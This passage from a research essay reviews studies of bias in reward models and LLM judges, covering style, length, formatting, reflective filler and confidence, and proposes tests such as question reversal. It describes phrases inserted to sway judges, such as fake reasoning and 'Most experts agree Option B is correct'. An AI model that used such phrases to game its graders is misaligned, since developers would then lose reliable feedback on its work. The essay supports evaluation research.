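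Each response comes in three styles. GPT-4o's ordinary output is detailed and uses Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed version in plain text, and summarised that to make a concise one. Pairing every style of right answer with every style of wrong answer gives a three-by-three grid:

| Right answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, Markdown |
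|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

The right answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and the wrong answer does in the hard ones. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the right answer higher, so guessing would give 50%. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on all three splits.

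None of the leading models did so in 2024. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average, with 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its accuracy on hard comparisons was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Of the 20 best models, 13 scored below 50% on hard comparisons.

Converting these accuracies to log-odds, the scale that Bradley-Terry scores use, allows a rough comparison between style and correctness. When the styles match, the right answer has an advantage of 1.08. This advantage rises to 2.09 when the right answer has the more elaborate style and falls to −0.14 when the wrong answer does. The more elaborate style therefore affected this model's preference about as much as correctness did.

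The dataset may cause much of this. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a different base model, Gemma 2 9B, on the later version of the Skywork data and found a similar pattern, with 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% on the three splits.

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of the 20 models in the 2024 comparison, scored higher on the hard split (69.4%) than on the easy one (57.5%), which suggests a preference for plainer responses. A developer who looked only at hard accuracy could mistake this opposite bias for a lack of bias.

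The same idea works for LLM judges. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test with wrong answers that use equations, step headers and labels, and correct answers in plain text. The paper also includes wrong answers that combine scholarly jargon with invented citations. A judge misled by one of these might have been responding only to the citations, not the jargon.

### Longer correct answers in mathematics

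Length is easier to test cleanly in mathematics, because a solution can get longer while its final answer stays the same. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (*One Bias After Another*, 2026) used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They had a Llama model attempt each problem 100 times and selected one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be at least two to three times longer. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477.

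A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the wrong one equally often in both forms. None of the five models tested did:

| Reward model | Concise correct beats wrong | Verbose correct beats wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |
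| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |

DeBERTa, a much older model, could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were of similar length. It scored 83.7% on the verbose solutions mainly because it favoured longer solutions. The four newer models, by contrast, were less likely to prefer a correct solution when it was longer. Fein and colleagues call this an overcorrection and attribute it to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for verbosity.

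Some of the drop might have another cause. The researchers checked the answers in the original solutions but do not report checking the long versions, and a small language model may make mistakes when it expands a solution. They also rewrote each solution only once, so any changes the rewriting introduced appear in the long version but not in the wrong solution.

The same newer models tended to give higher scores to longer responses on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, with correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. This doesn't necessarily contradict the mathematics result, because the correlations pool responses to different prompts, whose scores are not comparable.

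### When a feature overturns a correct choice

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, ask how often a surface feature changes a grader's mind. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs in which people have already marked the better response. A language model removes the feature from the better response and adds it to the worse one. A grader that chose correctly before the rewriting and wrongly afterwards has been swayed:

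bias sensitivity rate = pairs judged correctly before and wrongly after / pairs judged correctly before

Leaving out pairs that the grader misjudged before the responses were altered helps to separate bias from a lack of knowledge. A grader that treats 7 as the square root of 36 will choose the wrong response with or without headings.

The benchmark covers 12 biases, three of which bear on this section. "Beauty" means attractive formatting, so it is close to structure. "Concreteness" is the nearest to jargon, though it covers specific details and numbers as well as complex terms. The rates for some of the graders were:

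| Grader | Length | Formatting | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% | 45.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 1.7% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B, v0.2 | 22.2% | 46.8% | 18.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

Accuracy on the unaltered pairs predicts these rates poorly. The AllenAI model and Skywork-Reward-V2 were almost equally accurate on those pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but the biases that apply to reward models swayed the AllenAI model about twice as often overall (23.3% against 11.4%).

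The AllenAI model's results on length are also hard to reconcile. It often switched to preferring the worse response when it was lengthened and the better one was shortened, yet it gave lower scores to long correct solutions on GSM8K, the mathematics test. It may reward length in ordinary conversation and penalise it in mathematics, or shortening the better responses may have removed content that made them better. A single figure for "length bias" would hide the difference between the two tests.

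### How the tests can go wrong

Rewriting a response to change one feature can also change its content. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to make responses longer "but change *nothing* else", although any meaningful words it added would also change the content. Their jargon instructions did not include that restriction. They asked for language suited to a technically proficient audience, and then for language that a non-expert could understand. Most crowdworkers are probably non-experts, and specialists might not reject the technical version four times out of five, as the crowdworkers did.

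A more basic problem with the structure test is that the printed instruction for taking structure out again copies the one for sycophancy and covers only removing agreeable language. If the researchers used it, both versions may have kept their lists. The strong preference for the structured version suggests a printing error, but anyone repeating the test would need to write a new instruction.

To catch rewrites that altered the content, Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge the rewritten pairs and discarded those where it disagreed with the original human choice. This removed 209 of 500 length pairs and 196 of 500 formatting pairs. Gemini may have disagreed with some of the human choices even before the rewriting. It may also share the biases being tested, in which case the filter would discard pairs that reveal them.

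Even after filtering, Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3.1 8B went from wrong to right on 243 rewritten pairs and from right to wrong on 288, across the biases that apply to reward models. The features were arranged to mislead the model, so the changes from wrong to right probably reflect incidental effects of rewriting. The bias sensitivity rate counts only changes from right to wrong, and some of those must be incidental too.

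RM-Bench has a similar weakness. Its concise chat responses average about 40 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with more than 400 for the Markdown versions. A summary that short could leave out the error that made a response wrong, or the detail that made one useful.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested structure, length and jargon using only one-sentence questions in English, which limits what their results cover. The git question would qualify, but a request to draft a contract or the fifth message in a conversation about a bug would not. People may want more structure in the contract and less in the conversation.

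Their samples are also small. With 91 pairs, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Testing four reward models on the same pairs reduces this error less than adding new pairs would, because an unusual question affects all four models. The tests can detect the large gap between models and people on jargon, but could miss a gap of five points.

### The newest reward models

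Bharadwaj and colleagues' findings may also be out of date. The Llama 3.1 8B reward model they used is the Skywork v0.2 model in the JudgeBiasBench table. In that table, formatting overturned 46.8% of the v0.2 model's correct choices, compared with 20.4% for Skywork V2 on the same base model. Wang and colleagues report that its developers trained V2 on 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million, and describe its robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench as state of the art.

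It is less clear whether jargon still has the effect that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. Sensitivity to concreteness fell from 18.3% to 7.9% between the two Skywork models, but that test mixes technical terms with numbers and other details. The evidence for LLM judges is even older. It comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations behind the models now available to developers.

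*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a small V2 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, before trying to repair it. The model scored 59.96% on RM-Bench's hard split, well above the 46.6% of the leading model in 2024. But it still rated a wrong answer in a more elaborate style above the right one in two cases out of five.

The same model did much worse on Arena-StyleConflict, a set of human votes selected because people preferred the plainer response, and agreed with the voters only 22.9% of the time. Some low scores are expected, because selecting these votes also selects voters who had unusual tastes or clicked carelessly. But InternLM2-7B, an older reward model, agreed with the same votes 50.7% of the time, although it scored slightly lower on RM-Bench's hard split, at 58.25%. A reward model that does well when style competes with correctness may therefore still fail to favour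 the plainer of two acceptable answers when people prefer it.

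## Testing a grader for self-analysis

Bharadwaj and colleagues did not include self-analysis among their five features. Self-analysis is harder to test than a numbered list because a response that examines its own reasoning sometimes finds and corrects a mistake. When that happens, the self-analysis has changed the answer and is no longer a surface feature.

### Three kinds of self-analysis

Self-analysis covers displayed deliberation, criticism of one's own answer, and stated uncertainty. In a response to the git question, each could help the user or add nothing:

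| Kind | Text that helps | Text that adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed deliberation | "Wait, `git revert` would take the changes out of the files. `git reset --soft HEAD~1` keeps them." | "Hmm, let me think about this carefully." |
| Criticism of one's own answer | "The `git revert` command above would remove your changes, so use `git reset --soft HEAD~1` instead." | "My explanation could have been more thorough." |
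| Stated uncertainty | "I don't know whether you have shared this commit. If you have, resetting will put your history out of step with your colleagues' copies." | "I may be wrong about this." |

*Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes words such as "wait" and "hmm" as containing little about the task but signalling that the model is changing its approach. However, a model can write "wait" and then continue with the same approach.

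Where the self-analysis appears also matters. Reasoning models write a long intermediate text, called a reasoning chain, before their final response, and deliberation there can still change the answer. Response B's closing reflection comes after its recommendation, so it could help only by correcting that recommendation.

### Phrases that imitate deliberation

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, gave LLM judges pairs of responses from four preference datasets and varied which response came first. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, picked the better response more often when it came second. On one dataset, it did so 85% of the time when the better response came second and 60% when it came first. The team suspected that the judge treated the earlier text as reasoning and the later response as its conclusion. When they inserted "wait, wait, wait...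 let me think about it" between the two responses, judges from the DeepSeek family favoured the second response even more. The team called this superficial reflection bias.

Training a model to reason cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, favoured the second response more strongly than R1 did, with 93% and 39% on the same dataset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the two models share training data.

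The follow-up, Wang, Fan and colleagues' *The Emperor's New Chain-of-Thought* (2025), puts numbers on the effect. For Truthy-DPO, one of the four datasets, the researchers placed the worse response second and inserted the phrase just before it. The last column below gives each judge's accuracy in the earlier study, with the same dataset and order but no phrase:

| Judge | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase | Earlier study, without the phrase |
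|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49% | 37% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 52% | 42% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 71% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 38% | 59% |

The phrase lowered the accuracy of the two reasoning models by 10 to 12 points and that of the other two by 4 or 5. On the log-odds scale, it lowered R1's accuracy by 0.49 and GPT-4o's by 0.20, so the difference isn't just due to their different starting accuracies.

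However, without the phrase, R1 was right 73% of the time in the earlier study and 49% in the follow-up. The sample or the prompt must have differed between the studies, and that difference changed R1's accuracy twice as much as the phrase did.

It is also unclear which response the phrase belongs to. Another inserted phrase, "However, on second thought", followed a correct first option, and a judge could reasonably read it as the writer withdrawing that option. On that reading, the response that showed second thoughts lost, which is the opposite of rewarding self-analysis.

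The follow-up also tested longer passages placed after both options, and a later version of the paper calls the overall effect fake reasoning bias. Short appeals such as "Most experts agree Option B is correct" did the most damage, lowering average accuracy on the preference datasets from 68% to 42%. Passages that imitated a change of mind, from "Initially, I thought Option A was correct" to a case for Option B, did less damage. Both kinds contain advice about which option to choose, and a judge that follows them may be deferring to that advice. The result therefore doesn't show how the judge would score a response that includes self-analysis but no such advice.

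Warning the judges about such fallacies raised accuracy on chemistry questions by up to 10 points, but mostly failed on Truthy-DPO.

The first study included a partial check on whether any added text would have had the same effect. It also attached irrelevant sentences to one of the responses, such as "Answer A will go hiking this weekend". On the dataset with the largest effect, average accuracy fell from 75% to 57% when the sentence was about the better response, and rose to 84% when it was about the worse one. Irrelevant text therefore counted against the response it was attached to. These results are not directly comparable with those for the reflective phrase, because that phrase stood between the two responses rather than inside one.

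### Judges that see the reasoning

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) used real reasoning chains instead of inserted phrases. Each judge marked one answer at a time as right or wrong, first without the chain that produced it and then with that chain. The judges did not reason before giving their verdicts.

One test used 500 factual questions that a small model, Qwen3-8B, had answered. Only 23% of its answers were right. The following figures, calculated from the published results, show how often five of the judges accepted wrong and right answers:

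| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without chain | Wrong answers accepted, with chain | Right answers accepted, without chain | Right answers accepted, with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

The weaker judges accepted many more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer, but it also rejected almost half of the right answers. It may have noticed flaws in the reasoning and marked answers wrong even when they were right. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every judge, including the stronger ones, accepted more answers than it did without reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that even DeepSeek's wrong answers came with plausible, well-structured reasoning.

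One of their examples shows that a visible check can do little to make an answer correct. When asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B wrote that it needed to make sure, considered 1957, which is the date in the answer key, and settled on 1958.

A chain contains arguments and facts as well as deliberation, so these results don't isolate self-analysis. To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the chain, such as one about the Earth's orbit. GPT-4o had accepted 50.6% of the answers when it saw no reasoning and 48.6% when it saw the chain without these sentences. Inserting them at the start of the chain reduced acceptance to 18.4%, while inserting them at the end reduced it only to 39.2%. Anyone who uses filler as a control for self-analysis therefore has to choose its content and position carefully.

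### Whether reflection changes the answer

Rewarding reflection would make some sense if it usually improved the answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often it does in the reasoning chains of eight models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used a language model to find each candidate answer in a chain, and counted everything after the first one as reflection.

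More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged. Reflections that corrected a wrong answer mostly made up less than 2% of the total. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of each model's tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because reflection cannot improve a first answer that is already correct. If a model's first answers are right 70% of the time, a gain of 3 percentage points means reflection removes a tenth of its errors. Whether that justifies using up to half of the tokens on reflection depends on how serious an error would be. Kang and colleagues also found that the models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find.

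Reflection had a different benefit in training. The researchers made versions of the training data by cutting reasoning chains off after the first, second or later candidate answer, up to the sixth. They trained two small models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the versions with the most reflection than on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this, and later corrections for only 0.3. Developers may have good reason to keep reflection in the training data for reasoning chains, but these results don't support showing it to users.

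*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the checks that two reasoning models made after reaching answers to mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by fixing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

More specific self-criticism worked better. The researchers took 62 cases in which one of these models had failed to correct itself, cut the reasoning off after the first wrong answer, and prompted the model to identify the cause of the error, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. This produced the right answer in 43 cases. Because the test included only wrong answers, it doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would turn into wrong ones. A simple second attempt might also have fixed some of the 62. Still, the result suggests that reflection can help when it identifies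 what went wrong. In one chain of reasoning they quote, the model found that its area for a triangle contradicted the problem, traced the error to coordinates meant only for the drawing, and started again.

A grader that rewards the word "wait" may not be rewarding reflection. In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) stopped two small reasoning models from using about 30 such words, though the models could still check their work with other wording. The larger model's accuracy then rose from 63.7% to 66.0% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 38.7% to 41.5% on academic questions, but fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics.

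These gains are weaker evidence about reflection than they seem. The list of blocked words included ordinary ones such as "I", "we" and "let", and blocking other words of similar frequency also raised accuracy on the hard reasoning tasks, to 64.9%. The researchers also limited each output to 4,096 tokens, so blocking the words may have helped partly by letting more reasoning chains finish within the limit.

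Researchers still disagree about what these words do. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) cites evidence that suppressing them reduces models' performance only slightly, but also evidence that changes of direction in a chain of thought coincide with shifts in the model's internal state.

### When the judge does the reasoning

Reasoning models can have clear advantages as judges, although the studies of inserted phrases might suggest that developers should avoid them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy by about 10 points, and its accuracy on the hardest chat comparisons rose from 60.1% to 78.8%.

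Reasoning also made the judge less sensitive to several distractions. After another model lengthened the rejected responses, the judge's consistency score was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. When the judge was given an irrelevant remark about one of the responses, the scores were 93.8% and 89.2%.

This is a better comparison than R1 against GPT-4o, which differ in much more than whether they reason. But the distractions Jayarao and colleagues list do not include phrases that imitate reflection. Reasoning could make a judge more accurate overall and still leave it open to being misled by "let me think about it", so someone choosing a judge would need to test both its overall accuracy and its response to such phrases.

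### Stated uncertainty

Reward models may penalise self-analysis that reports low confidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) tested reward models on responses that ended with a confidence score. All the models tended to favour high confidence scores over low ones, though to different degrees. In one comparison, the two responses were identical except for the score.

A grader's preference for confidence is a mistake only when the answer is wrong, because the user is then better off with a warning. A useful test would therefore compare confident and hesitant versions of both right and wrong answers. On the git question, a grader should prefer the confident version of the correct answer, `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, but the hesitant version of the wrong one, `git revert HEAD`. A grader that always preferred confidence would fail only the second comparison.

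A grader could learn the same preference from human labels, since crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study wrongly judged uncertain responses to be less accurate. Numerical confidence scores may affect a grader differently from phrases such as "I may be wrong", so a test should include both.

If a grader rewards deliberation but penalises uncertainty, adding a paragraph that contains both could leave the score unchanged, and the tester would miss both biases. Each kind of self-analysis therefore needs its own test.

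### A test with neutral filler

Most of the evidence here concerns LLM judges that choose between options or mark answers right or wrong. It does not show whether a reward model scores an ordinary chat response higher for including a paragraph of self-analysis. The confidence study did test reward models, but only on stated confidence.

A direct test would compare three versions of the same response:

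1. the answer alone
2. the answer with a paragraph of self-analysis that changes nothing
3. the answer with a paragraph of neutral filler of the same length

The answer can stay the same word for word, so this test doesn't need the double rewriting used for structure and jargon. For a prompt x, the scores give two separate effects:

effect of added text = r(x, filler) − r(x, alone)

effect of self-analysis = r(x, self-analysis) − r(x, filler)

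Suppose, with invented numbers, that Response A scores 2.0 alone, 2.3 with filler and 2.8 with self-analysis. Without the filler version, we would attribute the whole 0.8-point increase to self-analysis. Comparing all three scores shows that 0.3 points came from the extra text and 0.5 from the self-analysis itself. A 0.5-point gap corresponds to a predicted preference of 62% for the version with self-analysis over the one with filler.

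Choosing the filler is the hard part. Judges penalise off-topic sentences, so using them as filler would make self-analysis look good by comparison. A sentence restating the question stays on topic, but a grader might reward it for showing attention to the request. It would be safer to use two kinds of filler, such as a restatement and a general remark about git that adds nothing to the answer, and check that they give similar results. The filler should also go where the self-analysis goes, before the answer for deliberation and after it for self-criticism. Reviewers would need to remove any paragraph that added a relevant fact.

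People should then vote on all three pairs of versions, so that the tester can calculate skew and miscalibration for each pair. Comparing only self-analysis with filler could miss the main problem. People might like the answer alone best, self-analysis second and filler least, while the reward model scores self-analysis highest, filler second and the answer alone lowest. Both rankings put self-analysis above filler, but the model would still reward adding a paragraph that people would rather not read.

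The test should also include wrong answers. If `git revert HEAD` with a paragraph of empty reflection scores higher than `git reset --soft HEAD~1` alone, the grader has weighted self-analysis above correctness. Another response should recommend `git revert HEAD`, then point out the mistake and end with the right command. The grader should score this corrected response above one that "double-checks" the wrong command and confirms it. The corrected response need not score above Response A, because a user who copies its first command will still run the wrong one.

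With 400 prompts, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, half that of the 100-prompt tests of structure and jargon. The test would also have to show LLM judges each pair in both orders, because DeepSeek-R1's accuracy changed by up to 25 points when the better response moved from first to second.

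## Testing whether a grader reads the question

A grader can detect headings, technical terms and reflective phrases in a response without looking at the question. A reward model receives both the question and the response, but its score may still depend mostly on how the response reads. In this test, a grader counts as reading the question if its preference between two responses reverses when the question is changed so that the other response becomes the right one.

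### Why training doesn't require it

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that a dataset seldom contains the same two responses under different prompts. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning which responses look better, without using the prompts.

One study tested whether the scores from QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, depend on the question. It took response pairs from two of the model's training datasets, swapped each prompt for others from the same dataset, and recalculated the gap between the two responses' scores. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

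It is hard to say how bad this is, because both responses are usually irrelevant to a randomly chosen prompt, and the better written one may still deserve the higher score.

A similar problem arises in mathematics. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that removing the problem statement barely changed reward models' scores, while altering numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them significantly. A worked solution often repeats the figures from the problem, so a grader can check much of it without the statement. But a grader that relied on the solution alone would also accept a flawless solution to a different problem.

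A clearer test uses a second question that reverses which response is right.

### The question-reversal test

Take two neighbouring questions about git:

- **Keep:** Which command undoes the last commit but keeps the changes?
- **Discard:** Which command undoes the last commit and discards the changes?

Response A is still `git reset --soft HEAD~1`. For this test, Response B is now the single line `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, which also resets the user's files to the earlier commit. A answers the first question and B answers the second. They have the same format and length, so the grader can't use either feature to choose between them.

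Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Question | Score for A | Score for B | r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Discard | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts that a person would choose A 77% of the time on the first question and 69% of the time on the second, where A is wrong. Half the sum of the two gaps gives the part of the preference that is independent of the question, and half the difference gives the part that depends on it:

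independent part = (1.2 + 0.8) / 2 = 1.0

dependent part = (1.2 − 0.8) / 2 = 0.2

The gap is 1.0 + 0.2 on the first question and 1.0 − 0.2 on the second. Changing the question moved the preference in the right direction, but not far enough to reverse it. The preference reverses correctly only if the part of the gap that depends on the question (here 0.2) is larger than the absolute value of the part that doesn't (here 1.0).

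Three invented graders show why a tester should report both parts:

| Grader | Gap on Keep | Gap on Discard | Independent part | Dependent part | Correct reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | no |
| Second | 4.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | yes |
| Third | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | yes |

The second grader has the same general preference for A as the first, but the question affects its choice much more than that preference does. The third has no general preference and correctly switches its choice when the question changes, but it predicts only a 55% chance that a person would choose the right answer, so a small bonus for headings could make it choose the wrong one.

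The main result should be the share of pairs in which the grader's preference reverses correctly. Ordinary accuracy is misleading here because a grader that ignores the question will choose the same response both times and be right exactly once, scoring 50% on accuracy and 0% on reversals. A grader that guessed at random would also score 50% on accuracy, but would reverse correctly in a quarter of pairs.

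An LLM judge that returns only a choice gives no score gap to analyse, but the tester can still count how often its choice reverses when the question is swapped. Because judges can favour the first or second position, each pair of responses needs four verdicts, with both orders tested under each of the two questions. The judge passes if all four are right, which would happen one time in 16 if it chose at random.

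### Comparing scores within each question

A response scoring higher on the question it answers than on the other question doesn't by itself show that the score depends on whether the response answers the question. In the example, B answers the Discard question, and its score rises from 0.8 on the Keep question to 2.3 on the Discard question. But A's score also rises, from 2.0 to 3.1, although A answers only the Keep question.

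Both rises could come from the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Subtracting 1.3 from both Discard scores would change A's to 1.8 and B's to 1.0. A would then score higher on its own question than on the other, but the gap between A and B would still be 0.8 and every predicted preference would be the same. Lamparth and colleagues note that such a constant doesn't affect the policy that training aims for either.

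The two gaps are comparable because the constant cancels out within each one. Their difference is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, twice the dependent part.

*The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF* (2023) introduced an earlier test of this kind, Contrast Instructions. It pairs instructions with similar wording but different meanings, and takes the response people preferred for each. One of its measures is whether a reward model scores a response higher with its own instruction than with the other. The paper acknowledges that training teaches reward models to rank responses, not instructions. A model could therefore fail this measure because of the arbitrary constant, even if it ranks the responses correctly under both instructions.

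### From two questions to many

Mao and colleagues split the reward in a similar way, but over many prompts. They call the two parts prompt-free and prompt-related. For a given pair of responses, the prompt-free gap is the number d that satisfies:

average over prompts of sigmoid(r(x, A) − r(x, B) − d) = 1/2

d is the number that, when subtracted from every gap, makes the predicted chance that A wins average 50% across the prompts. What remains of each gap is its prompt-related part. For the two git questions, d is 1.0, because the remaining gaps of 0.2 and −0.2 give chances of 55% and 45%. With two equally weighted questions, d is always the simple average of the gaps.

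With more questions, the average score and the formula can favour different responses. Mao and colleagues imagine one response that scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, and a second that scores 0 on those prompts and 1 on the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second about 1, although the second is better on 99.9% of prompts. Their formula gives a prompt-free gap of about 1 point in favour of the second response, because the sigmoid limits the influence of any single prompt.

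The result also depends on which prompts go into the average. If the average includes only a pair's original prompt, d equals the whole gap and the formula counts the entire preference as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues call a pessimistic estimate. A reported split is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the prompts used.

They also tried adding reversed questions to the training data. For half the pairs in SHP, an open preference dataset, they added a copy in which they asked for the longest or shortest possible response, whichever made the originally rejected response the right one. The resulting reward model, with about a billion parameters, gave the originally rejected responses higher scores regardless of the prompt, although a model that used the prompt could have learned from both versions. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for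 a model trained only on the original pairs.

Accuracy recovered to 51.6% when the researchers prioritised pairs with small prompt-free gaps. All three models scored close to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about larger ones. It does show that a reward model can be trained on reversed questions and still not learn to use them.

In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. They treated a large error as a sign that the response had departed from what the user wanted. When they compared preferred responses with versions rewritten in a different style, the original had the smaller error in up to 87.7% of cases.

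However, the decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. It seems to measure whether a response is about the question, not whether it answers the question correctly. `git revert HEAD` is also about undoing a commit, so it might pass such a check on the Keep question.

### Neighbouring instructions in LLMBar

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, an early benchmark that uses neighbouring questions. It has 419 pairs of responses, in which one response follows the instruction and the other does not. For the 134 pairs in the Neighbor subset, the researchers searched a dataset for a second instruction that was close to the first but different enough to need another answer. A weak model answered the original instruction and a stronger model or a person answered the neighbouring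 one, so the wrong response tended to be better written.

The researchers then discarded pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 95% of a sample from this and the other adversarial subsets.

| Grader | Accuracy on Neighbor pairs |
|---|---|
| Reward model trained on choices by language models | 17.9% |
| Reward model trained on human choices | 38.1% |
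| GPT-4, simple prompt | 64.2% |
| GPT-4, with rules for judging | 78.7% |
| GPT-4, with rules, its own criteria and a reference answer | 85.4% |

The rules included putting honest execution of the instruction first. Adding them raised GPT-4's accuracy as a judge by 14.5 points, so its errors came partly from how it weighed the instruction against other qualities.

Guessing would give 50%, so both reward models usually preferred the response to the wrong instruction. This is partly because Zeng and colleagues kept pairs that another grader had already judged wrongly. On LLMBar's more natural pairs, the two models scored 68% and 70%.

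LLMBar tests each pair of responses under only one of the two instructions. A grader that always chose the better-written response would do very badly on the Neighbor subset, but very well on the same pairs with the neighbouring instruction. Testing both instructions would separate a general preference for good writing from a failure to understand one instruction.

### The Focus subset of RewardBench 2

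*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a larger test. Of its 1,865 prompts, 495 belong to Focus, one of six subsets. For each Focus prompt, a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt so that a response to the new version no longer suits the original. The grader must choose the one ordinary response to the original prompt over three such off-topic responses, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

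Some of the scores published in 2025 were:

| Grader | Type | Accuracy on Focus |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | reward model | 98.4% |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B | reward model | 96.2% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | reward model | 90.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | LLM judge | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 80.5% |

Researchers still use the benchmark, for instance in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), but developers have since replaced these judges with newer models, which may do better.

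The reward models' scores are far higher than those on LLMBar, but a reward model can be good at rejecting off-topic responses and still let style outweigh correctness among on-topic ones. The original Skywork model scored 96.2% on Focus yet failed more than half of RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where style competes with correctness.

A reward model could also do well on Focus without using the question. The ordinary and off-topic responses come from different procedures, which might leave differences in style that the model can detect. Malik and colleagues manually checked the method for creating the off-topic responses, but not every example. A simple control would be to score the same four responses with the prompt removed. If accuracy stayed well above 25%, the responses themselves would contain clues to the correct choice.

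The LLM judges' errors are harder to explain. Of the 21 leading graders for which Malik and colleagues list scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate on mathematics (89.8%) and the least accurate on Focus, where it made nearly 100 errors. Some of these may be reasonable choices, because the response labelled off-topic may be an acceptable answer to the original prompt. But the newer Skywork model disagreed with the benchmark on only about eight prompts, so mislabelled examples can't account for most of Gemini's errors unless Skywork was relying on a difference in style.

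### An irrelevant reply as a routine control

Replies unrelated to the prompt have sometimes scored well on automatic benchmarks, so every test of a grader should include some. The simplest way to get them is to shuffle good responses among the prompts, so that each prompt is also paired with a response written for a different one. For the Keep question, the unrelated reply might be a correct one-line command for resizing an image.

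The irrelevant reply should be similar to the right answer in length and format. The tester then counts how often the grader prefers the irrelevant reply. This should almost never happen, so even a modest sample is informative. If the right answer wins all of 400 comparisons on different prompts, the true failure rate is probably below 0.75%, the upper limit at 95% confidence.

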